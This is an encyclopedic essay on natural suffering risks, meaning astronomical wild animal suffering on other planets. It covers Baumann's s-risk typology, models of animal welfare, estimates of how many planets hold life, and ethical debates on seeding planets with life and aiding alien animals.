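# Natural suffering risks: astronomical suffering that no agent causes

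## What natural s-risks are and how they differ from other s-risks

Natural suffering risks, or natural s-risks, are possible situations in which natural processes, rather than a powerful agent, cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The usual example is a universe in which wild animals starve, fall ill and eat one another on a great many planets. The term comes from Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that studies how to prevent very bad futures. His essay *A typology of s-risks* (2018, revised 2022) sorts s-risks by whether the suffering comes from agents who want to do harm, agents pursuing some other goal, or nature.

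Writers on the long-term future usually compare s-risks with existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The two categories only partly overlap. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives the example of an empty universe, which would be an existential catastrophe but contain no suffering. The distinction is even clearer for natural s-risks, since animals could be suffering on distant planets whether or not humans had ever existed.

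Only sentient beings can suffer. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) define sentience as the capacity for negative or positive mental states, and they consider the evidence overwhelming that it is widespread among animals. Most sentient beings on Earth are wild animals. Baumann thinks that people who picture nature as idyllic overlook the hunger, injury, disease, conflict, and predation these animals experience. The standard term for this is "wild animal suffering."

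### How much suffering makes an s-risk

In a footnote to the 2022 text, Baumann says that the suffering must exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, which means something like a thousandfold or more. If a typical inhabited planet held about as much suffering as Earth does, a natural s-risk would require at least a thousand such planets.

Factory farming is far too small to be an s-risk. Horta and Rozas collect estimates that humans kill more than eighty billion land vertebrates and two trillion aquatic vertebrates a year for food and other uses, and perhaps tens of trillions of sentient invertebrates. But that suffering is already part of the present total, and an s-risk would have to be a thousand times larger than that total. In the FAQ, Baumann calls factory farming "structurally similar" to an s-risk but smaller in scale. However bad the lives of Earth's wild animals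 are, their present suffering is not a natural s-risk either, because it is also part of the total and is confined to one planet.

If animals are already suffering on thousands of other planets, their suffering is "current" too, so read literally, it could never exceed current suffering. Baumann plainly means to count it as an s-risk, so the comparison has to be with suffering on Earth. His FAQ makes this explicit by defining s-risks as events whose suffering would vastly exceed all that has existed on Earth so far. *Non-Negligible*, an undated essay from his group, the Center for Reducing Suffering, compares s-risks with everything in history "that we know of". Both wordings set a higher bar than the footnote does, because they include all past animal suffering as well as the present.

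Another definition, from Max Daniel's 2017 talk *S-risks* for the Foundational Research Institute, describes s-risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average amount across all possible futures, weighted by their probability. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) narrows the comparison to suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over. On this definition, whether a thousand planets of suffering animals would qualify depends on how much suffering the rest of the future could contain.

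Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, a review of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, finds such a high threshold "too restrictive" because it excludes industrial animal farming, and argues that nobody can say exactly where a bad future becomes an s-risk. Rozas would count as an s-risk any possible future that may bring about substantial suffering. The drawback for the present topic is that wild animal suffering on Earth would then qualify immediately, and suffering would no longer have to be astronomical to count.

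Rozas's second objection is harder to answer. Baumann counts total suffering, so a galaxy full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of mild discomfort, would be a serious s-risk if enough beings lived there. The example shows that an s-risk depends on the amount of suffering, not on net welfare (good experiences minus bad ones). Wild animals on many planets could therefore make up a natural s-risk even if their lives were good on balance.

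How much that should worry someone depends on their moral views. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and DiGiovanni describes a weaker and a stronger form. Under the weaker form, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also brings a much greater amount of good. Under the stronger form, some suffering has "lexical" priority, meaning that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Views can also be suffering-focused to different degrees. Someone who would refuse to add a case of kidney stones to the world in return for a thousand more experiences of falling in love holds a more suffering-focused view than someone who would accept. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, can agree that s-risks are terrible and still put more effort into making a happy future likely. Baumann thinks that reducing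 s-risks is a plausible priority on many moral views, especially suffering-focused ones.

### Three ways it could come about

An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to cause suffering on a huge scale. The agents responsible are either indifferent to the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the sacrifices needed to do so. One of Baumann's examples is an advanced AI system that learns about human psychology by running vast numbers of simulations containing minds that can suffer.

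Agential s-risks involve intent. A sadistic ruler with technology far beyond today's, who hurts people because he enjoys it, would be a simple case.

Baumann then observes that suffering can also occur "without any powerful agents being involved", and gives wild animals as an example. He defines a natural s-risk as the possibility that such suffering "takes place (or will take place in the future) on an astronomical scale". Because the definition covers the present as well as the future, natural suffering on this scale may already exist. A wolf that kills a deer is an agent of a sort, but the definition excludes only suffering that involves agents powerful enough to produce it on a cosmic scale.

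### Where the border with incidental s-risks runs

Baumann gives two examples of natural s-risks: wild animal suffering that is common on many planets, and wild animal suffering that "eventually spreads throughout the cosmos". But if human civilisation spread it, for instance by terraforming other planets, Baumann would class that as an incidental s-risk.

The clearest example of a natural s-risk would be animals already suffering on thousands of planets that no civilisation has ever visited.

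Suppose an asteroid strikes a living planet and throws debris into space. Some microbes survive the journey to another planet, where sentient animals evolve over a very long time. Baumann does not discuss this case, but under his definition the animals' suffering would be natural, however far it spread, because no agent caused it.

Humans could bring about the same result on purpose. Terraforming means altering a planet so that Earth life can live on it. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, describes proposals to make Mars steadily more hospitable until plants and animals could live there. Directed panspermia means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless worlds in the hope that a few take hold and life evolves there. DiGiovanni classifies both as incidental s-risks, and Baumann classifies terraforming the same way. DiGiovanni explains that if the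 people who seeded the planets did nothing to protect the resulting animals from predation, disease and other harms, the suffering of Earth's whole evolutionary history would repeat itself, on average, on each of a large number of worlds. Their motive might be benign, such as a love of untouched nature.

Seeding can also happen by accident. Horta and Rozas point out that nobody can completely sterilise a spacecraft, so every mission carries some microbes, and that an Israeli lander carrying tardigrades (tiny, tough invertebrates) crashed on the Moon in 2019. If enough animals eventually descended from such organisms, their suffering would be an incidental s-risk because it would be a by-product of exploration. The same outcome would be a natural s-risk if a drifting rock had carried the organisms instead of a spacecraft.

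The hardest case to classify is a civilisation that discovers many planets with suffering animals and leaves them alone, although it could help. The presence of a powerful agent seems to clash with the definition. DiGiovanni still classes this as a natural s-risk, and Baumann's text suggests the same. Baumann concedes in a footnote that "risk" is perhaps the wrong word for suffering already under way, but says he will keep using it to mean the risk "that we won't do what we could do to reduce such suffering".

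DiGiovanni gives three reasons why a capable civilisation might not intervene. It might not care about the animals. It might care somewhat but put other goals first, including the wish to leave their world undisturbed. Or it might fear that intervening would make things worse. The first two are almost exactly the attitudes that Baumann attributes to the agents behind incidental s-risks, who are either indifferent or unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to prevent the suffering. Natural and incidental s-risks can therefore involve the same attitudes, and they differ only in whether the civilisation started the suffering or found it.

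Horta and Rozas group s-risks differently, putting the neglect of wild animals and the spreading of wild animals beyond Earth under a single heading, as avoidable harm that comes from indifference. Their grouping is better for someone who wants to change human attitudes, since the same change would help with both. Baumann's is more useful for deciding what to do, because people can prevent an incidental s-risk of this sort by not seeding planets, whereas a natural one requires someone to intervene. Reducing natural s-risks can also conflict with preventing the others. DiGiovanni notes that human descendants who settle space could relieve natural suffering there, but would also be in a position to cause suffering of the other two kinds.

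The original version of the typology may have dealt with the unaided animals more directly. According to an AI-generated abstract of the December 2018 text, in a bibliography at stafforini.com, Baumann used the same three categories and also distinguished s-risks "by action and omission", a distinction missing from the 2022 text. A machine-written abstract is weak evidence of the essay's contents, but the distinction would fit this case well because the suffering has a natural origin and continues through an omission.

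### Unknown risks and risks out of reach

Baumann also classifies s-risks by features other than their cause, such as whether humans, nonhuman animals or artificial minds suffer. Natural s-risks, as he describes them, mainly concern animals.

Baumann also distinguishes known s-risks, which people can already conceive of, from unknown ones. He compares us to scholars in the Middle Ages, who could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and allows that all the scenarios he lists might account for only a small fraction of the total s-risk. Unknown incidental and agential s-risks involve mechanisms or motives that nobody has thought of yet. An unknown natural s-risk can instead be suffering that already exists but that nobody has noticed. Baumann suggests that new insights might reveal astronomical amounts of natural suffering in the universe, despite appearances.

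Baumann also asks whether a given s-risk is influenceable, meaning that it is possible in principle to prevent, however difficult in practice. This matters more for natural s-risks than for the others, because nature may have produced suffering animals in places that no one from Earth can ever reach. The expansion of the universe carries distant objects away from us, which puts a physical limit on how much of space is reachable. Baumann calls suffering beyond that limit "lamentable but not worth our attention or effort".

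He adds the qualification that, according to some decision theories (accounts of what makes a choice rational), a person may affect even regions that no signal can reach, if decision-makers there reason in similar ways. On such a theory, someone who decides to help the animals within reach has reason to expect that similar reasoners far away are deciding the same. Few people would base a plan on this, but it means that what we can influence depends partly on philosophy as well as on physics.

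Baumann leaves open how likely or severe the various s-risks are, except to say that natural s-risks "generally seem less worrisome than the other categories". He gives two reasons. First, the available evidence, such as the lack of any observed alien life, does not suggest that wild animal suffering or anything like it is common in the universe. How strongly the lack of observed alien life supports this view is a question for biology and astronomy. Second, he sees little reason to expect that nature will later start producing suffering on such a scale in some new way.

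## Evidence from biology and astronomy on how much natural suffering exists

The scale of natural suffering depends on how many planets have sentient animals and how much those animals suffer. Astronomers have only indirect evidence about the number of such planets. The only evidence about how much animals suffer comes from Earth, and biologists and philosophers disagree about how to interpret it.

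### Why most animals die young

Suppose a female frog lays 10,000 eggs in her lifetime, and the population stays the same size from one generation to the next. On average, two of her eggs become adults, one to replace her and one to replace their father. The other 9,998 die before they can breed. If four survived instead of two, the population would double every generation and be about a million times larger after twenty.

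Many species lay eggs on this scale. A table reproduced in *Towards Welfare Biology*, by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995), lists 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per brood for the bullfrog, 8,500 per spawning for the American lobster and two million for the common scallop. Biologists call the strategy of having many young and caring little for each "r-selection". Humans and elephants are closer to K-selection, the opposite strategy of having few young and caring for them a lot.

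Horta, in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010), argues that people misjudge nature because they picture large adult mammals. Most animals are small and r-selected, and they die soon after birth, usually because they starve or are eaten. They have little time for anything pleasant, so Horta concludes that there is far more suffering than happiness in nature.

Death rates alone don't establish that conclusion. An egg that a fish swallows has presumably felt nothing. To infer suffering from early death, we need to know when sentience begins, how long dying takes and how much it hurts. Estimating net suffering also requires knowing what pleasures the animals had before they died.

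Horta makes a rough estimate of how much young Atlantic cod suffer in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes that a million adults each lay two million eggs, that one egg in ten hatches, that there is a one-in-ten chance the young fish are sentient, and that each suffers for ten seconds before dying. That comes to 200 billion seconds, or more than 6,300 years, of expected suffering each time the population spawns. The figure should be roughly halved, because he counts males as laying eggs too. The total is large even at ten seconds per fish, but if young cod are not sentient, the true figure is zero.

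It is hard to tell from their behaviour which animals are sentient. Ng uses flexible behaviour as the test, arguing that an animal with only fixed responses would gain nothing from being conscious. But a single automatic action doesn't show that an animal lacks consciousness, because conscious beings also act automatically. A goose that has started rolling a stray egg back to her nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away. Similarly, Ng noticed that he sometimes reached to push in his car's choke just after seeing that it was already in.

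### Ng's model and its correction

Ng also tried to derive the balance of suffering and enjoyment from evolutionary theory. In his model, enjoyment rewards success and suffering punishes failure, and the difference between the two motivates the animal. Both feelings use biological resources, such as energy.

Let *n* be the number of animals that fail for each one that reproduces. A successful animal has enjoyment *E*, at cost *C*<sub>E</sub>, and a failing one has suffering *S*, at cost *C*<sub>S</sub>. Natural selection makes *E* + *S* as large as possible for a given total cost, *C*<sub>E</sub> + *nC*<sub>S</sub>. The best split satisfies

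*nE*′(*C*<sub>E</sub>) = *S*′(*C*<sub>S</sub>),

where the dashes mean the extra feeling gained from one more unit of cost. Suffering has to yield *n* times as much at the margin because the species pays for it *n* times. If both feelings have the same diminishing returns, each failure will then hurt less than each success pleases. Ng thought that the failures would still win by weight of numbers, so that total suffering, *nS*, would exceed *E*. He called this the "Buddhist Premise".

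Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that this last step was wrong. In their counterexample, each feeling grows in proportion to its cost raised to the power of 3/4, which still gives diminishing returns. The equation then gives *E* = *n*³*S*. With ten failures per success, the successful animal's enjoyment is a thousand times each unsuccessful one's suffering, so total enjoyment is a hundred times total suffering. With a power of 1/2, the totals are equal, and with a power of 1/4, total suffering is nearly five times total enjoyment.

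In the model, suffering must predominate if the *square* of the function relating cost to feeling has diminishing returns. Nobody has measured that function in any animal. Groff and Ng try a logarithmic function because perception often works that way. People can tell a 100 cm line from a 110 cm line about as easily as a 10 cm line from an 11 cm line. In this version, animals with more intense experiences tend more towards suffering, while a higher failure rate can raise or lower average welfare, depending on the species. The analogy between judging lines and producing pain is loose, and Groff and Ng present it only as suggestive.

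In a blog post about the paper, Groff stresses that suffering may still predominate in nature. But he worries that many writers have cited the 1995 result, or cited others who relied on it, without realising how much depended on it. Tomasik replied that he had never given the model much weight and would rather watch videos of wild animals and read about their lives. Ng also argued informally that it is hard to imagine a good life for an animal that starves or is caught before it can mate. That argument doesn't need the faulty proof, but it relies on our ability to imagine the experience of animals such as tadpoles.

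### Could wild lives be better than they look?

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) argue that writers on the subject have replaced an idyllic picture of nature with a hellish one. They point out that most predators kill quickly, since prey that is still alive might escape. Even slow kills usually take only minutes. Fear may also dull pain. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. Starvation and disease can take days or weeks, but Browning and Veit expect long deaths to be less intense, and even weeks are a small part of most adult animals' lives.

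Prey animals feed in different places and breed less when predators are around, and some writers infer that they live in constant terror. Browning and Veit reply that an animal can be cautious without feeling afraid, and that natural selection should limit chronic stress because it damages the body.

They also think that critics of nature leave out most of its pleasures. Hunger comes with the enjoyment of eating, and cold with the comfort of a warm den. Young animals play, birds may enjoy singing, and just being alive and exploring could feel mildly good. A young animal that dies before breeding may still have had some of these pleasures. It may also be only dimly sentient, because a brain that uses a lot of energy is of little use to a creature whose survival is mostly luck.

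Browning and Veit then rework Horta's cod example. Two million eggs, with his other assumptions, produce 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. They compare this with the lives of the two survivors, which last 16 years each. If the suffering rates 100 out of 100 for intensity and the adults' lives average just 0.1 on the positive side, they calculate that pleasure outweighs suffering by more than eight to one. Their inputs actually give a ratio of about five to one. The larger problem is that they compare eggs from a single spawning with whole adult lives. If the cod spawned six times, there would be about 14 days of suffering and less than 12 days' worth of pleasure at the same intensity, so suffering would outweigh pleasure.

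Raising the adults' average from 0.1 to 1 would reverse the result again. The result depends on how an adult cod usually feels, which no one knows how to measure, and Browning and Veit themselves say that without better methods the debate is an exchange of intuitions.

Natural s-risks depend on the amount of suffering, not on net welfare, so the doubts about infant animals' sentience and the pain of dying matter more here than whether suffering outweighs happiness. If infant animals are not sentient or dying causes little pain, the total could be much smaller.

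### Would it be the same on other planets?

O'Brien (2024) thinks wild animals suffer because of general features of natural selection, so he expects similar results on any planet where sentient life evolves. One of these features is scarcity. Organisms that reproduce faster leave more descendants, and populations grow until food or some other resource runs short. Another is antagonism. Living things are a source of food, so predators and parasites can survive by exploiting them. Neither feature depends on the particular chemistry or anatomy of life on Earth.

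But microbes also compete, starve and consume one another, presumably without suffering. O'Brien's argument therefore applies only once sentience has evolved. It also doesn't establish how many offspring alien animals would have, or at what age those offspring would become sentient.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a 2025 draft paper, gives a different argument, that natural selection favours suffering directly. Pain steers animals away from injury, illness and predators, and there is some evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward. Missing a reward can also be frustrating, while avoiding a punishment is often not especially enjoyable. Alien animals might therefore suffer in ways comparable to animals on Earth, even if they look nothing like them.

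This is a good reason to expect some pain wherever animals learn from experience, but a weaker guide to how much. Groff and Ng discuss a related finding, that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and attribute it to losses in the wild being more likely to be fatal. On that account, animals would try harder to avoid losses even if suffering were no easier to produce than enjoyment. Pain that teaches an animal to avoid danger is also of little use to a hatchling that dies the first time it encounters danger, and most of the deaths in the life-history argument are of this kind.

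Both O'Brien and the draft rely on evidence from Earth alone. The draft argues that, without other data, we have no reason to expect animals elsewhere to suffer more or less than those here. That makes Earth a reasonable basis for a first estimate, but with a very wide margin of error. The draft is mainly about life that humans would spread, which would descend from Earth organisms and might inherit some of their traits. Life that began independently would not share this ancestry.

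Frogs, oysters, lobsters and flies all have far more young than can survive, despite their very different bodies and habitats, which is some evidence that the pattern is general. But Earth provides almost no evidence about how often sentient animals evolve, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where sentient life evolved, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion.

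### How many planets would it take?

A natural s-risk requires about a thousand planets like Earth if Baumann's threshold is read as a thousandfold. The Milky Way has roughly 100 billion stars, so one such planet for every hundred million stars would be enough. In 2020, NASA scientists used data from the Kepler space telescope to estimate that the galaxy has at least 300 million potentially habitable planets around Sun-like stars. If that estimate is right, one in 300,000 of those planets would need to have sentient animals to meet the threshold.

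A thousand planets may be too few, because much of Earth's present suffering isn't natural. O'Brien estimates that wild vertebrates endure between 18.2 million and 1.82 billion years of suffering each year. Both figures assume one minute of net suffering per death, with ten trillion deaths for the lower figure and a quadrillion for the higher. He estimates about 16 billion years for animals that humans use for food. If other planets have wild animals but no farms, matching a thousand times Earth's total would take about 10,000 planets on his higher estimate for wild vertebrates and nearly 900,000 on his lower one. Even 900,000 is only about one planet for every 110,000 stars.

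These numbers are very rough. O'Brien regards a minute of suffering per death as extremely conservative, and he leaves out invertebrates. If insects can suffer, wild animals could account for a far greater share of Earth's suffering, and the number of planets required would fall back towards a thousand. It would also fall to about a thousand planets with animal histories as long as ours if the comparison were with all the suffering in Earth's history, as in Baumann's FAQ, because factory farming has existed for only a tiny fraction of that time.

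The threshold is much easier to meet if we count planets beyond the Milky Way. The observable universe contains roughly 100 billion galaxies of similar size, so one suitable planet for every ten billion billion stars would be enough, although no one could reach most of those planets from Earth.

### What the silence means

Baumann's main reason for worrying less about natural s-risks is that we have seen no alien life. But the searches people usually have in mind look for technology, such as radio signals or enormous structures. Present telescopes could not detect a herd of animals or an ocean full of fish on a planet around another star.

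The silence could still be indirect evidence that animals are rare, because if they were common, some might have become intelligent and built things we could see. The strength of this evidence depends on how often that happens and how long the results last. Animals have lived on Earth for about half a billion years, and humans have used radio for little more than a century. If a thousand planets had the same history and we looked at each at a random moment in its animal era, we should expect silence, because the chance of finding even one using radio would be around one in 4,000.

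The silence would be stronger evidence if civilisations tend to last for millions of years and spread across the galaxy. A single early civilisation might then be visible almost everywhere, so seeing none would be some evidence that few planets had ever produced animals capable of starting one. But the silence could equally mean that animals are common and civilisations are rare.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), argue that our failure to detect other civilisations should not surprise us much. They examine the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets, the share of suitable planets where life begins and how long a civilisation stays detectable. People often use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little we know.

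Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's simplest example has nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives every star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilisation, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. But if the nine values are drawn at random many times, the galaxy is empty in about a fifth of cases. Using ranges that reflect actual scientific disagreement, they put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way at 53% to 99.6%, and in the observable universe at 39% to 85%.

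Those figures are for civilisations. An estimate for animals doesn't need the factors for technology and how long it lasts, but it still needs the chance that life begins at all, which is by far the most uncertain factor. The same reasoning therefore applies. The galaxy may well have no other planets with animals, or it may have many millions. Someone who was 99% sure that there were none, but gave a 1% chance to one animal planet per thousand stars, would have an *expected* number of a million such planets. That is well above the threshold, even though the most likely number is zero.

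### Possible signs of life

Finding life that began independently of ours would narrow the uncertainty more than further radio silence would. Two recent candidates have drawn particular attention.

In April 2025, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported that the James Webb Space Telescope had found signs of dimethyl sulfide, dimethyl disulfide or both in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet about 124 light years away. Marine microbes produce most of the dimethyl sulfide on Earth. The signal fell short of the usual standard for a discovery, and other teams who reanalysed the data that year found no statistically significant evidence of either gas. Scientists had already detected dimethyl sulfide on a comet, which suggests it can form without life.

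The stronger candidate is Cheyava Falls, a Martian rock that NASA's Perseverance rover examined in 2024. It has small spots containing iron minerals, alongside organic carbon. In September 2025, the rover's scientists reported in *Nature* that microbes could have produced this pattern, as they do in some sediments on Earth, but the scientists could not rule out chemistry without life. The rover drilled a sample that laboratories on Earth could test much more thoroughly, but the sample is still on Mars.

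If microbes turn out to have lived on Mars and to have originated independently of life on Earth, that would suggest that life starts easily, because it would have begun twice in one solar system. Microbes related to ours would be much weaker evidence, since rocks have travelled between Mars and Earth and life could have begun only once and then spread. Even an independent origin would not show how often microbes lead to animals. Life on Earth is about four billion years old, and for roughly the first seven-eighths of that time there were no sentient animals.

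## Moral arguments about spreading life and about aiding alien animals

Anyone who wants less natural suffering in the universe has to decide whether humans should start life on lifeless planets and whether they should help animals suffering on planets that already have life. Philosophers and space scientists have written much more about the first question. Suffering on a seeded planet would be an incidental s-risk, but the arguments about it are also relevant to what we might owe to animals that evolved without us.

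### The case for spreading life

In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), the chemist Michael Mautner defends "panbiotic ethics", the view that we should maximise life in every habitat we can reach. All known organisms use genes to make proteins and proteins to copy genes, and Mautner values that process itself. Organisms behave as if survival and reproduction were their purpose. He infers that humans, as living things, share this purpose and ought to safeguard and spread life.

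That inference is weak, because natural selection explains the behaviour but doesn't establish what anyone should do. But people can value life without relying on that inference. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, imagines the last person on Earth, who knows that everything else will painlessly die out after her. She could save some living things with a fair amount of effort, but doesn't bother. Sivula expects most of us to think she acted wrongly, even though no human is left to suffer for it.

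Mautner measures success by ∫*B*(*t*)d*t*, the total mass of living things, *B*(*t*), added up over time. He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilogram-years of life before the Sun dies. He says that quality of life matters too, but his measure leaves it out, so a kilogram of starving fish counts the same as a kilogram of algae. He would send microbes to a few hundred young solar systems, perhaps with plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals "to start higher evolution".

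In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), the physicist Claudius Gros proposes a more selective plan, the Genesis Project. Many planets may be habitable for at most one or two billion years, which is probably too short for complex life to evolve unaided. A small robotic probe would make bacteria and more complex single-celled organisms in an on-board gene laboratory and drop them from orbit. This would skip three to four billion years of evolution, and plants and animals could follow once enough oxygen had built up. Gros says the mission would not be for human benefit, and he rules out planets that already have multicellular life.

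Gros also asks whether it is right to bring life to a planet that will soon become uninhabitable, and answers that death is as much a part of life as birth. This addresses the worry about death but not the hunger and disease that the animals would go through first. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) argues that seeding could satisfy most ethical systems if probes avoided planets with signs of life. This precaution would protect existing organisms but do nothing for the animals that evolved later.

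Terraforming also has current advocates. Erika DeBenedictis and colleagues published "The Case for Mars Terraforming Research" in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025. A habitable Mars might benefit people, which could count in favour of terraforming it. Seeding a planet around another star would benefit almost no one on Earth, so the case for it has to rest on the value of the new life.

### When seeding would be worthwhile

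Sivula argues that the value of seeding depends on which theory of value is correct and how common life already is. If only humans matter in themselves, there is little point in seeding other solar systems. If every living thing matters, seeding is most valuable when life is rare, because the galaxy might otherwise have no life left once the Sun makes Earth sterile, in 1 to 3.5 billion years. If only complex or sentient life matters, there is reason to seed planets even in a galaxy full of bacteria, but much less reason if animals are already common.

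Concern for suffering conflicts most sharply with views that favor spreading life when life is rare. Biocentrists, who value living things for their own sake, then have the strongest reason to seed other planets with life. But a galaxy with little life also has little natural suffering, so the seeded planets could end up with nearly all of the galaxy's suffering.

Sivula concludes that humanity should hold off on seeding life until more research has been done. He first presents a case in which seeding seems worthwhile even to someone unsure whether extra life has value, because the possible gain is enormous and the only possible loss is wasted resources. But this case omits the possibility that the new animals would suffer more than they enjoyed, which could make the loss as large as the gain. He still argues for caution in his dissertation, *Essays in space ethics* (2025).

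### What creators owe

In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), O'Brien argues that if animals evolved on a seeded planet, the mission would probably do more harm than good. He also argues, without relying on a sum of suffering and happiness, that whoever creates sentient beings has duties to them, much as parents do to their children, including a duty to give them a reasonable chance of flourishing. The people who launched a seeding mission could not fulfil these duties because they would be long dead before the first animal was born.

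One objection is that the senders create only microbes, which have no interests, and that animals would appear too long afterward to be anyone's responsibility. Human parents also have distant descendants they can't look after, but those descendants usually have parents of their own, while most wild animals get little or no care from anyone. Animals would also be a foreseeable result of a mission like Gros's, since its purpose is to make complex life possible.

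O'Brien's argument is weaker against a mission to a planet where animals are unlikely to evolve, such as one that will become uninhabitable before much oxygen builds up. A biocentrist who values bacteria could agree to seed only such planets and still spread a great deal of life. This restriction would be unacceptable to someone who values only complex life, and to Gros, who is looking for short-lived planets where animals would have time to appear.

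### The cost of waiting

In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until people can predict its long-term results. Sandberg explains in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that one of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism, the view that what matters is how living beings feel. Their agreement makes the proposal more persuasive than if both had started from a suffering-focused view. They also worry that countries do not coordinate their use of space technology. A one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores might be enough for a mission, and Sandberg expects small countries and wealthy individuals to be able to afford such a mission soon.

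The longer we wait, the fewer galaxies we can reach, because the universe is expanding. Soryl and Sandberg calculate that we lose about three galaxies a year, and with them about a billion potentially habitable planets, according to the space blog Centauri Dreams. But even if just a billion galaxies were within reach today, waiting a century would lose only about one in three million of them.

A much greater drawback is that humans might die out before spreading life anywhere. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity will not survive the next century.

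Soryl and Sandberg still favour waiting, largely because seeding may be irreversible. If we wait, we can seed planets later, but nobody could recall microbes that had spread across a planet many light years away. Extinction and the loss of galaxies are irreversible too, so a committed biocentrist might reasonably want to launch soon. But launching now has an expected value of roughly zero for someone who thinks a great good and an equally great harm are about equally likely. On Ord's figure, waiting a century would give that person a five-in-six chance of deciding with better information.

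### Three defences of seeding

The 2025 draft *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* is unsigned and does not name a journal. It builds on research funded by the Center for Reducing Suffering. The author tries to show that spreading life beyond Earth is wrong without assuming that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, and rejects three opposing arguments.

One objection is that if nature is too cruel to copy, we should also wipe out wildlife on Earth, which seems absurd. The author replies that it can be wrong to conceive a child you intend to abandon without it being right to kill orphans. This is convincing if killing is worse than not creating a life, as most people believe. But it doesn't address phasing out wild animals through contraception, without killing any. To oppose that, the author would need other reasons, such as our uncertainty about whether wild lives are worth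 living, or the draft's suggestion that living without wild animals would harm human values. The author accepts that the argument against copying nature also counts against spreading wildlife into deserts and other nearly lifeless parts of Earth.

Another defence is that nature contains more pleasure than suffering, so the new animals would be better off existing. The author answers that the evidence is weak and that people disagree about how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of suffering. Both points are fair, but they also count against confidence that suffering predominates.

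The author's better reply is that a surplus of pleasure may not be enough. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone else's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and many people would refuse to create such a city. But a demanding standard for creating life could also imply that it was wrong to have children for most of history, when around half of them died before adulthood. Few people think it was wrong. Those children, however, had parents who tried to keep them alive, and they were far more likely to survive than a tadpole is.

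Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, objects that all life involves suffering, yet we choose to live. But the people making that choice have survived long enough to make it, unlike a hatchling that starves in its first week.

The remaining defence is that life or ecosystems have value apart from anyone's welfare. The author finds it presumptuous to say that animals ought to exist for reasons unrelated to how their lives feel to them. But the draft treats this defence as a claim about the animals' interests, which a biocentrist doesn't have to make. Mautner could admit that seeding would be bad for most of the animals and still think a living galaxy was worth it. Sivula notes that this won't persuade people worried about suffering unless they also place a very high value on the existence of life. The draft gives them good reason not to accept the suffering for the sake of a living galaxy,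 but it does not show that a biocentrist who accepts it is mistaken.

### Animals that evolved without us

Leaving lifeless planets alone would not help animals that already exist elsewhere. Milan Ćirković makes this point in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to Phil Torres. Torres had argued that settling space could make human extinction more likely. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus), he writes that people on different planets would gradually evolve into different species. Ćirković replies that if humans stay on Earth and die out, wild animals will go on suffering here and on an infinite number of other planets.

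The infinite number is speculation, but even if Ćirković is right, suffering elsewhere is no reason to create more. His point better supports keeping a capable civilisation alive, provided it would use its abilities to help.

Several philosophers think we have a duty to help wild animals when we can do so without causing greater harm. Oscar Horta and Catia Faria argue that we would save a starving child even if the famine had natural causes, and that an animal's species does not make its suffering matter less. Kyle Johannsen also defends a duty to intervene in *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020). He rejects destroying habitats to prevent suffering, but supports genetic changes that would dull pain in the young of species that have huge numbers of offspring. None of these arguments depends on the animals living on Earth.

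Most people think, however, that a duty to help is weaker than a duty not to cause harm, and that it depends more on how much it demands of the helper. So even if the same amount of suffering were at stake, it would be easier to show that we should not seed a planet than that we must send help to one. Even with perfectly safe methods, a rescue mission might take thousands of years and use resources that could help animals on Earth.

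Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, in *Zoopolis* (2011), object on different grounds. They regard wild animals as members of sovereign communities, entitled to live in their own way on their own territory. In their view, people may rescue an injured animal or avert a disaster, but should not try to abolish predation or starvation, because that would put wild animals under permanent human management. Horta answers that sovereignty deserves respect when a community can look after its members, and that a community in which nearly all members die soon after birth is more like a failed state.

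The sovereignty objection is partly weaker when help comes from afar, since helping need not involve settling the planet or taking anything from it. But a genetic change could affect every later generation, and the animals could not refuse it. Even if the methods are safe, this is still a reason to avoid remaking the lives of animals that cope well as adults, but a much weaker reason to let newly hatched animals die in pain when they cannot look after themselves.

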